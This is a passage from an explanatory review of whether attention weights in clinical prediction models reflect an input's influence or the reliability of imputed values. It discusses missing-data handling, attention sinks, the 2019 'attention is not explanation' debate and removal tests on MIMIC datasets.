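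The average weights differed considerably between the networks. White cell count and a history of cerebrovascular disease got high weights in the network that excluded gaps, but relatively low ones in the other two. The network with regression imputation spread attention more evenly, while the network with flags concentrated it on a few variables, including age, type of admission, the lowest coma score, urine output and whether the patient was on a ventilator.

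Zeng and colleagues suggest that imputed values attract attention because they contain information about other variables. If regression estimates lactate from blood pressure and pH, for example, the imputed lactate contains some of the same information as those two measurements. The attention weight on lactate may reflect the relevance of blood pressure. This is a reasonable explanation for the more even attention, but the researchers did not test it.

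The network with flags provides some evidence against the idea that missing values attract attention. Most of its highly weighted variables were rarely missing, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that most flags probably weren't informative enough. However, the network also had an input for whether each patient was on a ventilator, which made the flags for missing ventilator settings largely redundant. Flags might get more attention in a model without that input.

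These averages can't show whether a variable gets more weight when it is imputed. For the networks with imputation and flags, Zeng and colleagues averaged each weight over all patients, whether or not staff had measured the variable. For the network that excluded missing values, they averaged only over patients with a measurement. About 20% of the test data were missing, so the weights in that network would be roughly a quarter larger on average because the total was split among fewer variables. Separate averages for measured and imputed lactates would have been a better test.

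Some models use a separate token to mark missing values, and that token receives its own attention weight. *Learning Representations from Incomplete EHR Data with Dual-Masked Autoencoding* (2026) criticises an earlier clinical model, DuETT, for filling gaps with zeros and adding a missingness token that "competes for attention and computation". A large weight on that token would clearly be attention to the fact that a value is missing. When the same input carries both the imputed number and the fact that it is missing, one weight covers both.

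### When the imputation method changes the explanation

Even gaps that carry no information can change which variables a model appears to rely on. In a 2020 study, researchers randomly deleted 10% to 50% of the values from complete MIMIC-III records for 3,054 heart-attack patients. They filled the gaps, trained models to predict death within a year, and compared each variable's importance with its importance in models trained on the complete data.

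With 10% of values missing, the correlation was above 0.99 for logistic regression and for support vector machines, another standard type of classifier. It fell as more values were missing, and was generally lower for decision trees. The imputation method with the smallest error produced less stable predictions than the method with the second-smallest error. These measures of importance were not attention weights, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that a variable's apparent importance depends partly on how the software filled in the missing values.

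### Do attention models favour imputed values by mistake?

*PRISM* criticises earlier models that use attention to weight each variable for "inadvertently prioritizing imputed features". It cites two such models, AdaCare and AICare, but reports no measurements of their weights on imputed and measured values. It says this prioritizing leads to inaccuracies, but the only source it gives is a 2023 systematic review of deep-learning methods for imputation, which is about how to fill in missing values rather than how these two models distribute attention.

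The remark may reflect the experience of PRISM's developers, since one of them, Liantao Ma, was also the first author of the AdaCare and AICare papers. PRISM's attention map shows only one patient and compares two versions of PRISM, so it doesn't provide the missing evidence. The claim is plausible but has little published support.

Attention to an imputed value can improve predictions, as it would in the constructed hospital, but the word "inadvertently" also implies that it is a mistake. To test whether it was a mistake in AdaCare, researchers could replace the imputed lactates with other plausible numbers while keeping the information about which ones were missing. If the predictions hardly changed, the model was mainly using the absence of a measurement. If they changed a lot, it was relying on numbers that might be wrong.

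### When a hospital changes its routine

Suppose the hospital in the example starts measuring lactate in every patient on admission. The 600 patients who would previously have gone untested now have measured values of about 1.2. The model learned about low lactates from patients whose doctors were worried, and 5% of those patients died. It would therefore predict about 30 deaths among the 600, although only 12 would die.

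A cut in testing would be more dangerous. Suppose a supply shortage leaves 100 of the patients with a lactate of 3.0 untested. The model would treat them like the healthy patients who never needed the test and predict 2 deaths, when 15 would die. In a network with flags, like the one from Zeng and colleagues, the score for a missing lactate would be the same as before the shortage, because it was fixed in training. The attention weights would not show that lactate was now missing for a different reason.

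Chen and colleagues found the first of these problems in a real model. In a dataset of pneumonia patients, 91% had no recorded heart rate, and the software had entered zero for them. Nobody had a recorded rate between 38 and 125, apparently because staff hadn't recorded normal ones. The model added −0.04 to the log odds of death for a heart rate of zero and 0.22 for one in the empty range. If a hospital began to record normal heart rates, the predicted odds of death for those patients would rise by about 30% for no medical reason.

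Patterns of missing values can also change for administrative reasons. Gao and colleagues give the example of a hospital that requires nurses to tick a box after every routine check, which would remove the difference between patients with and without a recorded problem. Their model used ciclosporin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, as a predictor. They found that it was rarely ordered after 2017, so the pattern of missing values would then be very different from the one in their 2012 and 2013 training data.

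The evidence on moving a model between hospitals is mixed. In the test by Singh and colleagues, the mask still improved sepsis predictions from the whole record at a hospital the network had not trained on. But they also describe a 2019 sepsis prediction competition where scores fell substantially at a hospital whose data the competitors never saw. Scores fell more for models with elaborate representations of missing data than for models with a simple mask or none. The entries also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how they represented missing data.

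A hospital can look for such changes by tracking how often each variable is missing and how patients without a measurement fare. If untested patients start to die more often than the model predicts, the meaning of a missing value has probably changed. Gao and colleagues suggest that updating the model regularly can help, but advise checking what caused the change first. For example, retraining during a brief shortage of lactate tests could cause the model to misestimate the risk for untested patients once supplies returned.

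## Does a large attention weight mean a large influence on the prediction?

A large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large influence on the prediction. Suppose a model gives one input a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1. Its later layers convert each input's representation into points of risk (its projected value), 0.1 for the first input and 5 for the second. The first input then adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 points and the second adds 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so ranking them by weight would put them in the wrong order.

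### RETAIN's contribution formula

Choi and colleagues allowed for this in RETAIN. They calculate the contribution of variable *k* at visit *j* to the prediction *y* as

$$\omega(y, x_{j,k}) = \alpha_j\, W\big(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]\big)\; x_{j,k}$$

Here $x_{j,k}$ is the recorded value, $W_{emb}[:,k]$ is the column of numbers that the model's first linear map assigns to the variable, α and β are the two kinds of attention weight, and *W* is the final layer. Everything before $x_{j,k}$ acts much like a regression coefficient. A diagnosis code has a value of 1 when it is present, so its coefficient is also its contribution. For a laboratory result, the reader has to multiply the coefficient by the value to get the contribution.

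Choi and colleagues also suggest finding the influential visits by looking for the largest α. But in their formula, a visit with an α of 0.9 adds almost nothing to the prediction if the other factors are close to zero.

Under this formula, an imputed value can have no direct effect on the predicted risk even when its visit has a large attention weight. Heo and colleagues restate the formula for time-series data, and *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention* (2020) applies it to glucose forecasting, where the inputs are measurements instead of codes. A mean-filled lactate is 0 after standardisation, and the linear map has no constant term, so lactate's contribution is 0 whether the visit's α is 0.01 or 0.99. A carried-forward lactate of 4.1 is well above the mean, so its contribution grows with the weight.

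Filling a missing value with 0 can change the prediction even though the filled value contributes nothing directly. RETAIN computes α and β with recurrent networks that take the same values as input, so replacing the true lactate with 0 can change the weights on everything else. Suppose a patient has a heart rate of 1 at the first visit and a missing lactate, filled with 0, at the second. Both variables have a coefficient of 1 before the model applies α, and both visits have an attention score of 0. A true lactate of 3 would have raised the second visit's score to 2 and left the first visit's at 0, which would have reduced the heart rate's contribution from 0.5 to about 0.12.

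| Lactate at visit 2 | α, visit 1 | α, visit 2 | Heart rate's contribution | Lactate's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value, 3 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 2.64 |
| Filled in as 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Filling the gap quadrupled heart rate's contribution, although the heart rate itself didn't change. The formula can't attribute this increase to lactate because it holds α and β fixed.

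### Signs, mixtures and multiple heads

Softmax and sigmoid weights are never negative, so they can't show whether an input raised or lowered the predicted risk. A normal lactate and a very high one could both have a weight of 0.6, even if the first lowers the predicted risk and the second raises it. Unlike α alone, RETAIN's formula gives a sign, because β and the two matrices can have negative entries.

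Many models also apply their attention weights to hidden states that already mix several inputs. If a recurrent network processes the record first, its state at hour 11 contains information from hour 10. A wrong lactate value filled in at hour 10 can therefore affect the prediction through the hour 11 state, even if hour 10 has a weight of zero. RETAIN avoids this by weighting a linear map of each visit's values, and DATA-GRU avoids it by weighting the values themselves before its main recurrent network processes them.

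Transformers add another difficulty because each layer has several heads, each of which computes its own set of weights. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, point out that the two usual ways of combining these sets, the average and the maximum, can give very different results. Suppose a network has seven heads, as the networks trained by Zeng and colleagues do. One head gives lactate a weight of 0.70 and the other six each give it 0.02, while all seven give heart rate 0.15. Lactate then ranks above heart rate by maximum (0.70 against 0.15) but below it by average (0.12 against 0.15).

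With several layers, an input can also have a small weight in the last layer and a large effect through an earlier one.

### Attention sinks

Some tokens get large attention weights although they contain little information. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks, and *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of them. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of attention heads. Other sinks include patches of plain background in image models and the markers that separate sentences in BERT, an earlier language model.

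A common explanation is that softmax weights must add up to one. If nothing in the text is relevant to the token a head is processing, the head must still assign its weight somewhere, and weight on a token with a small value vector (the list of numbers that the weight multiplies) adds little to the head's output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) gives this explanation and describes the first token's value vector as close to zero.

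Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured how far such weights differ from what each token adds. They define token *j*'s contribution to the output at position *i* as

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\;\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\;\cos(o_i, v_j)$$

where $v_j$ is the token's projected value vector and $o_i$ is the attention layer's output. The three factors are the weight, the relative length of the vector, and how closely its direction matches the output's. For a single head, the contributions add up to one, but individual contributions can be negative. A one-dimensional example shows how a sink can mislead:

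| Token | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.80 | −0.1 | −0.08 | −30% |
| Lactate | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 111% |
| Heart rate | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 19% |

In a language model with 8 billion parameters, the attention weight alone explained 5.5% of the variance in contributions across all tokens. It explained 7.9% for the first token and 44.9% for the others. Multiplying the weight by the direction factor raised the figure for the other tokens to 83.4%. Attention weights in this model are therefore moderately informative about ordinary tokens and nearly useless for sinks.

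Sinks do affect the prediction, however. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value vector to zero, the model became steadily worse at predicting text. They suggest that small weights on many irrelevant tokens add up to an unwanted push in one direction, and that the sink cancels part of it. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) supports part of this account, since the sinks' value vectors pointed away from those of ordinary tokens in models from three families.

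They also removed tokens from four language models in the order given by each measure. Raw attention weights were the worst guide to which tokens mattered, and contribution weights were the best. This test excluded the sinks, so sinks alone can't explain the poor result for raw weights.

A clinical transformer could have sinks too. A height filled in with the mean is the same for every patient without a measurement, so the model might put spare attention weight on it. The height would then get a large weight even though nobody measured it and the model barely used it. This is only a conjecture, because the evidence above comes from models of text and images. It applies less to DATA-GRU, whose sigmoid weights don't have to add up to a fixed total.

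### The dispute of 2019

In 2019, researchers in language processing began to test in earnest whether attention explains a model's predictions. For *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained attention models to classify text, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their conclusions concern a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions before computing attention.

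They first compared the weights with two measures of influence. One was the gradient, which is how fast the prediction changes as a word's input changes, with the attention weights held fixed. The other was the change in the prediction after they deleted the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated. For film reviews, the average τ between weights and gradients was 0.37, so the two ranked about 69% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Across all tasks, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47.

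A simpler network, which processed each word separately and then averaged the results, had much higher correlations of 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network's correlations were lower because each of its hidden states can reflect every word in the text. They acknowledged that gradients are not a perfect standard and that many irrelevant words could lower τ. But gradients and deletion correlated better with each other than with attention, which would be surprising if noise were the whole explanation.

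In their second test, they checked whether different weights would have changed the prediction. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (or 0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the model had put much of its weight on "waste". Moving that weight to "was" left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. They found such alternatives for many texts, but one exception was the hospital notes of patients whom the model identified as diabetic.

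Mixed hidden states could produce this result if their projected values are similar. For example, if three states have projected values of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, any softmax weights give a total between 0.49 and 0.51. Even a large change in the weights would then barely change the prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether the weights identified which hidden states mattered, whatever words those states contained. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and checked whether the predicted category changed. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen weight.

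Serrano and Smith removed sentences from texts in four sets of reviews and questions. In 8% to 12% of texts, removing the top-weighted sentence changed the predicted category but removing a random one didn't. The reverse was less common. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the category. They suggest that several sentences often contain enough information to identify it. Clinical records are similarly redundant. Removing lactate may hardly change a prediction if pH and blood pressure already show that the patient is in shock, so a small effect doesn't prove that lactate is irrelevant.

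They then removed items from the top of the ranking down until the predicted category changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention usually took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking by gradient often took fewer still. In every model that mixed neighbouring words before computing attention, gradients needed fewer removals than attention on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, which seems a fairer summary than Jain and Wallace's title.

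### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. No trained model had produced those weights, and with 179 words in an average film review, a great many sets of weights can give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a serious alternative must come from one model whose attention weights differ from the original model's across the whole dataset.

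They first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. Giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.902 to 0.879 for film reviews but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for news articles. The news model barely needs attention, so shuffling its weights reveals little about whether attention explains a model's predictions.

Next they trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights varied without any attempt to change them. The weights were quite stable for short film-review sentences but varied a good deal for patients without diabetes, so Jain and Wallace's very different weights for that group look less remarkable.

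They then trained an adversary, a complete second model that tries to match the original model's predictions while using different weights. For each text, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where *a* is the adversary, *b* is the original model, TVD is the distance between their predictions, and λ sets how strongly training rewards different weights. For film reviews with a λ of 0.001, the adversary's weights differed from the original ones by an average of 0.615 on a scale with a maximum of 0.693. Its F1 score was 0.905, no worse than the original's. This supports Jain and Wallace more than Wiegreffe and Pinter's title suggests, because a real trained model can reach very different weights and predict just as well.

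The strongest evidence in favour of attention came from moving the attention weights to another model. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word separately, and imposed attention weights from different sources on it.

| Source of the weights | F1, full film reviews | F1, short review sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.888 | 0.817 |
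| Original recurrent model | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Adversary | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The simple network performed better with the original model's weights than with weights it learned itself, while the adversary's weights considerably worsened its performance. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter that is useful outside the model that produced them. The adversary's weights work only with the rest of the adversary.

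Attempts to build adversaries also don't always work. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same method on question answering and sentence inference, but the method didn't produce different weights.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Part of the dispute was about the meaning of "explanation". An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that one prediction can have many plausible explanations, so finding a second set of weights does not make the first useless. Someone who wants a faithful explanation has more reason to worry about a second set, because the weights then don't establish which inputs led to the prediction.

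An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. Suppose a model predicts a low risk of death because nobody ordered a lactate test, but its largest weight is on a normal blood pressure. A doctor would find that explanation plausible, but it would be unfaithful. If the largest weight were on the missing lactate test, the explanation would be faithful but might look absurd to the doctor. Serrano and Smith note that a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong prediction, since it describes how the model reached the prediction, not whether the prediction is correct.

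Heo and colleagues asked clinicians whether they agreed with the weights. Removing inputs and seeing how the prediction changes comes closer to testing faithfulness.

### How often the top input works against the prediction

The 2019 tests mostly measured how much an input mattered, not whether it supported the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the input with the largest weight and recorded whether the model became less confident in its original answer. If it became more confident, they counted a violation, because the input had been working against the prediction. They removed inputs in three different ways and averaged the results.

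The table shows the share of violations for restaurant and business reviews (Yelp), news articles (AgNews) and questions about pictures (VQA 2.0). The gradient here is the rate at which the prediction changes as the attention weight changes.

| Measure used to choose the top input | Yelp | AgNews | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
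| Weight × size of gradient, without its sign | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

The top-weighted input does not support the prediction in roughly three or four cases out of ten. Liu, Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to attention weights having no sign, and adding only the sign of the gradient substantially reduced the number of such cases.

However, the third row still has no signs, and it does slightly better than the fourth on all three datasets. Some violations therefore probably occur because the top-weighted input hardly affects the prediction. Removing such an input could raise or lower the confidence more or less at random, and even a tiny rise counts as a violation. The weight times the gradient would be low for such an input, revealing its small effect despite its high raw weight.

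The problem also worsened as Liu, Li and colleagues added layers to their networks. Combining the attention weight with the gradient reduced violations in most models but did not eliminate them.

### The theory since then

Lopardo and colleagues worked out exactly how attention relates to gradients in a small transformer with one layer. With a single head, the gradient of the prediction *f* with respect to the token's input vector $e_t$ is

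$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\left[W_v^{\top}W_\ell^{\top} + \frac{W_\ell\big(v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s v_s\big)}{\sqrt{d}}\,W_k^{\top}q\right]$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the change in the token's value vector, and the second from the change in the attention weights. $W_v$, $W_k$ and $W_\ell$ are learned matrices, *q* is the query that the token's key is compared with, and *d* is the key's length. The attention weight $\alpha_t$ multiplies both terms, so weights and gradients should agree to some extent. But the bracketed sum can be large, negative or close to zero. Lopardo and colleagues show that if the final layer maps the token's value vector to zero, the weight has no influence on LIME's explanation, whatever its size.

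LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. In the small transformer, a word's LIME score depends on the difference between what the word and its placeholder add. The measured influence of an imputed value also depends on what replaces it. Changing an imputed lactate from 2.6 to 2.5 will probably show little influence, while changing it to 8 may show a lot.

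Recent theory also helps explain why trained weights are often informative. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) proves that, in a simple attention model, one training step moves each token's representation in proportion to the token's association with the outcome. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) shows that another one-layer model begins to attend to the relevant signal after two steps. Neither result guarantees that the final weights in a large network measure influence.

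As of 2026, the question remains open in general. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews the earlier experiments and concludes that raw weights alone cannot establish what caused a prediction. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes the question as contested and notes that most of the early tests used text classifiers rather than models that generate text. Individual models can still pass a test of whether low weight means low influence. In *CVTA* (2026), a model for irregular time series, removing the three least-attended variables had almost no effect on the errors.

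The best-supported view is that an attention weight is one factor in an input's influence on the prediction. The weight tends to be a better guide to that influence in shallow models that don't mix their inputs before applying attention, and researchers have to test it in each model before relying on it.

### Which objections apply to reliability?

The experiments above test whether attention weights reflect an input's influence on the model's prediction, not whether a low weight means that a value in the patient's data is unreliable. In principle, a weight could track data quality perfectly without showing how much the value influenced the prediction.

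Suppose a model sets each weight to 1/(1 + variance), where a measured value has a variance of 0. A measured height gets a weight of 1, and the lactate imputed at hour 40, with a variance of 0.99, gets 0.50. If the later layers give height a projected value of 0 and lactate a projected value of 2, height contributes 0 to the prediction and lactate contributes 1. The weights rank the two values correctly by estimated reliability but not by influence. They would agree poorly with gradients in Jain and Wallace's comparison, but that would not show that they measure reliability poorly.

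Attention weights' lack of a sign doesn't matter for judging reliability either, since an unreliable value is unreliable whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk. The zero contribution of a mean-filled value also doesn't matter here. In RETAIN, it shows that the imputed lactate had no direct effect, but it doesn't show how far the imputed value was from the true one.

Mixing is a problem for both interpretations. A weight on a hidden state that summarises 40 hours of measurements can't show how reliable the lactate measurement from one of those hours is. Multiple heads are also a problem, because seven heads can give the same lactate measurement seven different weights, although it has only one error. Sinks could make an uninformative value look trustworthy. They would also take weight away from accurate measurements and make those look doubtful.

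The existence of alternative weights makes attention a weaker sign of an input's reliability. Training rewards a model for good predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary shows that very different weights can predict equally well. Two hospitals could train the same model on the same records and get different weights for the same imputed lactate value, even though the value's error is the same in both. This is less likely with DATA-GRU, which computes its weights from the imputation variance, but it can still happen.

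Even the best evidence for attention gives little support to reading the weights as a sign of reliability. In the film-review experiments, the original model's weights were useful to a second network because they identified the words that mattered. None of those words had been imputed, so the differences between their weights could not come from differences in imputation accuracy. The model gave "waste" a large weight because the word helps identify a bad review, so the weight reflects relevance, not reliability.

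## What do tests of attention in clinical models find?

In clinical models, raw attention weights usually identify influential inputs better than chance, but often less well than gradient-based methods. Retraining the same model can also produce quite different weights for the same patient. One of the most successful methods multiplies each weight by a gradient, so its results provide little evidence about raw weights. These tests all measure influence or stability, and none compares a weight with the error in a patient's data.

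### Attention over clinical notes

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, used hospital notes to repeat Jain and Wallace's earlier experiments. Their data came from MIMIC-III and the records of 7,174 patients who had hip or knee surgery at Massachusetts General Hospital. Their networks predicted readmission, death within a year, surgical complications, and which of 25 acute conditions a patient had.

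With a recurrent network, the average Kendall's τ between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.24 to 0.49, so the two ranked roughly 62% to 75% of word pairs in the same order. With a simpler network that processed each word separately, the average ranged from 0.55 to 0.89. As in the earlier experiments, agreement was probably lower with the recurrent network because recurrent networks mix inputs. *What went wrong and when?* (2020) also notes this problem for time series.

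Jain and colleagues shuffled the attention weights and searched for very different ones, and most predictions barely changed. For one intensive-care patient, the search moved much of the weight to other words, but the predicted probability rose only from 0.694 to 0.699.

In their third test, which was new, they fitted an ordinary logistic regression to the words in the notes and used a softmax to turn the sizes of the words' coefficients into attention weights. The table shows the AUC when they swapped these weights into a trained network and when they used them from the start of training.

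| Task | No attention | Learned attention | Regression weights, swapped in | Regression weights, from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 25 acute conditions | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

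Attention clearly helped these networks, but the learned weights were not essential. Networks trained with the regression weights scored within 0.01 of networks with learned weights, or higher. The learned weights weren't arbitrary, though, since replacing them after training lowered the score on the 25 conditions by 0.05.

In the regression, a word has the same score in every patient's notes, so the score can't reflect whether a particular entry is correct. If these fixed scores work about as well as learned weights, good predictions are weak evidence that the learned weights contain information about the quality of an individual record.

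### Removing the most attended variables

A removal test takes away the inputs with the largest attention weights and measures how much the predictions worsen. The best result for raw attention comes from *Can Attention Be Used to Explain EHR-Based Mortality Prediction Tasks* (Feng, Hanna and colleagues, 2023), which studied patients with haemorrhagic stroke (bleeding in the brain). The study started with 2,089 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III and dropped enough survivors to leave 614 patients, half of whom had died. Its transformer used the first 24 hours of data to predict death between days two and seven. It had an AUC of 0.849, compared with 0.822 for logistic regression and 0.817 for a recurrent network.

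Feng and colleagues compared feature rankings from attention with those from SHAP, which estimates a feature's contribution by averaging its effect on the prediction over many combinations of the other features. They replaced the highest-ranked features with random values, then did the same with the lowest-ranked ones. If a ranking is good, the model's performance should drop sharply in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

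| Model | Ranking | Change in AUC, top features replaced | Change in AUC, bottom features replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Size of coefficient | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression | SHAP | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| Recurrent network | SHAP | −0.25 | −0.01 |
| Transformer | Attention weight | −0.36 | 0.00 |
| Transformer | SHAP | −0.40 | −0.01 |

The drop of 0.36 left the transformer with an AUC of about 0.49, no better than guessing, so it depended on the features with the highest attention weights. Feng and colleagues conclude that attention surpasses SHAP, but they compare attention on the transformer with SHAP on the other two models, so the bigger drop could simply mean that the transformer was more fragile. On the transformer, replacing the features SHAP ranked highest caused a larger drop than replacing those with the highest attention weights. Attention did slightly better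 on the bottom features, because replacing those with the lowest weights hardly changed the predicted probabilities, while replacing those SHAP ranked lowest changed them by an average of 0.07.

Random values also make the size of these drops hard to interpret. The 196 summary features included the minimum, maximum, median and mean of each laboratory test. Replacing only the maximum lactate with a random number can put it below the minimum, which never happens in a real patient. Some of the drop may come from giving the model impossible records rather than from removing useful information.

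Feng and colleagues filled in missing values by multiple imputation before training. The test treats measured and imputed values alike, so it can't show whether the transformer gave less weight to the imputed ones, or whether doing so was justified.

### What replaces the removed value?

Most clinical models can't accept a missing value, so a researcher who removes one has to replace it. If the replacement is imputed, the test can make an influential input look unimportant. Suppose a patient's lactate was 2.6 at both hour 9 and hour 10. Deleting the second result and carrying the first forward gives the model the same 2.6, so the prediction may not change even if it depends mostly on lactate. Regression imputation can partly reconstruct the lactate value from pH and blood pressure, which restores some of the information the test was meant to remove.

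The problem is worst for values that were already imputed. If the software filled in a missing height with the average and the test replaces it with the same average, the input doesn't change, so the measured influence is zero however much the model relies on height.

The missingness mask can also change the prediction. Suppose a researcher takes a patient from the constructed hospital described earlier, deletes a measured lactate of 3.0 and fills the gap with the average, also 3.0. If the mask now marks the value as missing, the predicted risk falls from 15% to 2%, even though the lactate value is the same. If the researcher leaves the mask unchanged, the prediction stays the same.

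Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, show how much the replacement matters. They trained models on the first 48 hours of 28,626 stays in MIMIC-III and 46,140 in MIMIC-IV to predict death, readmission and long stays. They then removed the top-ranked measurements in three ways: deleting each one, replacing it with the variable's median, or replacing it with the same patient's nearest measurement of that variable in time.

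The table compares raw attention, listed first in each pair, with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradients along a path from a reference record to the patient's own. Each number is roughly the average change in the prediction as Yeo and colleagues removed a growing share of the measurements, so higher is better.

| Model | Deleted | Median | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
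| Transformer | 0.191, 0.112 | 0.085, 0.100 | 0.053, 0.060 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.068, 0.061 | 0.033, 0.086 | 0.019, 0.051 |
| HyMaTE | 0.143, 0.066 | 0.082, 0.098 | 0.051, 0.049 |
| STraTS | 0.038, 0.095 | 0.019, 0.106 | 0.016, 0.067 |

When Yeo and colleagues deleted measurements, attention did better than integrated gradients on three of the four models. When they replaced measurements with the median, attention did worse on all four, and on STraTS it did worse than a random order, which scored 0.025. When they used the nearest measurement, which they consider the most realistic replacement, attention did better only on HyMaTE, by less than the margin of error.

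This is probably because deleting a lactate result removes both the number and the fact that somebody ordered the test, while replacing it with the median removes only the number. Raw attention may be better at finding measurements whose presence matters than measurements whose values matter. However, deletion also shortens the list of inputs and makes the softmax redistribute its weights, which could account for part of the difference. The median test also favours integrated gradients, because Yeo and colleagues used a record of median values as the reference for that method.

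They also ran the reverse test, keeping only the top-ranked measurements and replacing the rest with nearby ones. For the pretrained transformer's predictions of death in MIMIC-III, keeping the 10% of measurements with the most attention changed the prediction by 0.250 on average, compared with 0.051 for a random 10%. In this model, the measurements with the most attention misrepresented the patient when used alone.

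All four of these models receive a list of measurements and no imputed values, so the test can't show how attention treats an imputed value or whether the weights reflect its reliability.

### Attention combined with gradients

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more positive about attention in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*. They conclude that attention, "when leveraged properly", is an efficient and faithful way to interpret predictions. They base this on a method that Chefer, Gur and Wolf introduced for transformers in 2021, and did not test raw attention.

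The Chefer method multiplies each attention weight by the rate at which the prediction changes as that weight changes. In outline, for one layer with *H* heads, it calculates

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\!\left(0,\; A_h \odot \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_h}\right)$$

where $A_h$ holds the attention weights of head *h* and *y* is the prediction. It then combines the results across layers to trace them back to the inputs. Suppose height has a weight of 0.80 and a gradient of 0.01, while lactate has a weight of 0.15 and a gradient of 1.2. Raw attention ranks height first, but the products are 0.008 for height and 0.18 for lactate. The formula sets negative products to zero, so it leaves out attention that worked against the prediction.

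Fan and colleagues tested the Chefer method and several others on three tasks in MIMIC-IV: predicting death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. They trained a transformer, a recurrent model called StageNet, and a version of StageNet with an added attention layer. The Chefer method needs attention weights, so it ran only on the transformer and the modified StageNet, which gave six combinations of model and task. The other methods ran on all nine.

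For about 1,000 patients per task, researchers removed the features that each method marked as relevant and measured the drop in the predicted probability. They then did the same with the features it marked as irrelevant. The method's score was the first drop multiplied by one minus the second, so drops of 0.30 and 0.05 would give 0.285. The table shows how often the Chefer method and integrated gradients scored higher than each alternative.

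| Alternative | Chefer method scored higher | Integrated gradients scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 5 of 6 | 8 of 9 |
| GIM | 6 of 6 | 8 of 9 |
| LIME | 5 of 6 | 9 of 9 |
| SHAP | 5 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| Random ranking | 6 of 6 | 9 of 9 |

The Chefer method beat integrated gradients in four of the six comparisons. If the two methods were equally good, the Chefer method would still win at least four about a third of the time, and Fan and colleagues describe them as comparably faithful. The Chefer method had a clearer advantage in speed, running about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. Fan and colleagues estimate that SHAP would need 300 hours to explain the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality dataset.

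One suggestion is to add attention layers to recurrent models to make them easier to interpret without reducing accuracy. This may be slightly optimistic about accuracy. The added layer lowered StageNet's AUC from 0.958 to 0.944 for predicting death and from 0.860 to 0.845 for predicting ketoacidosis, although a measure more sensitive to rare outcomes hardly changed.

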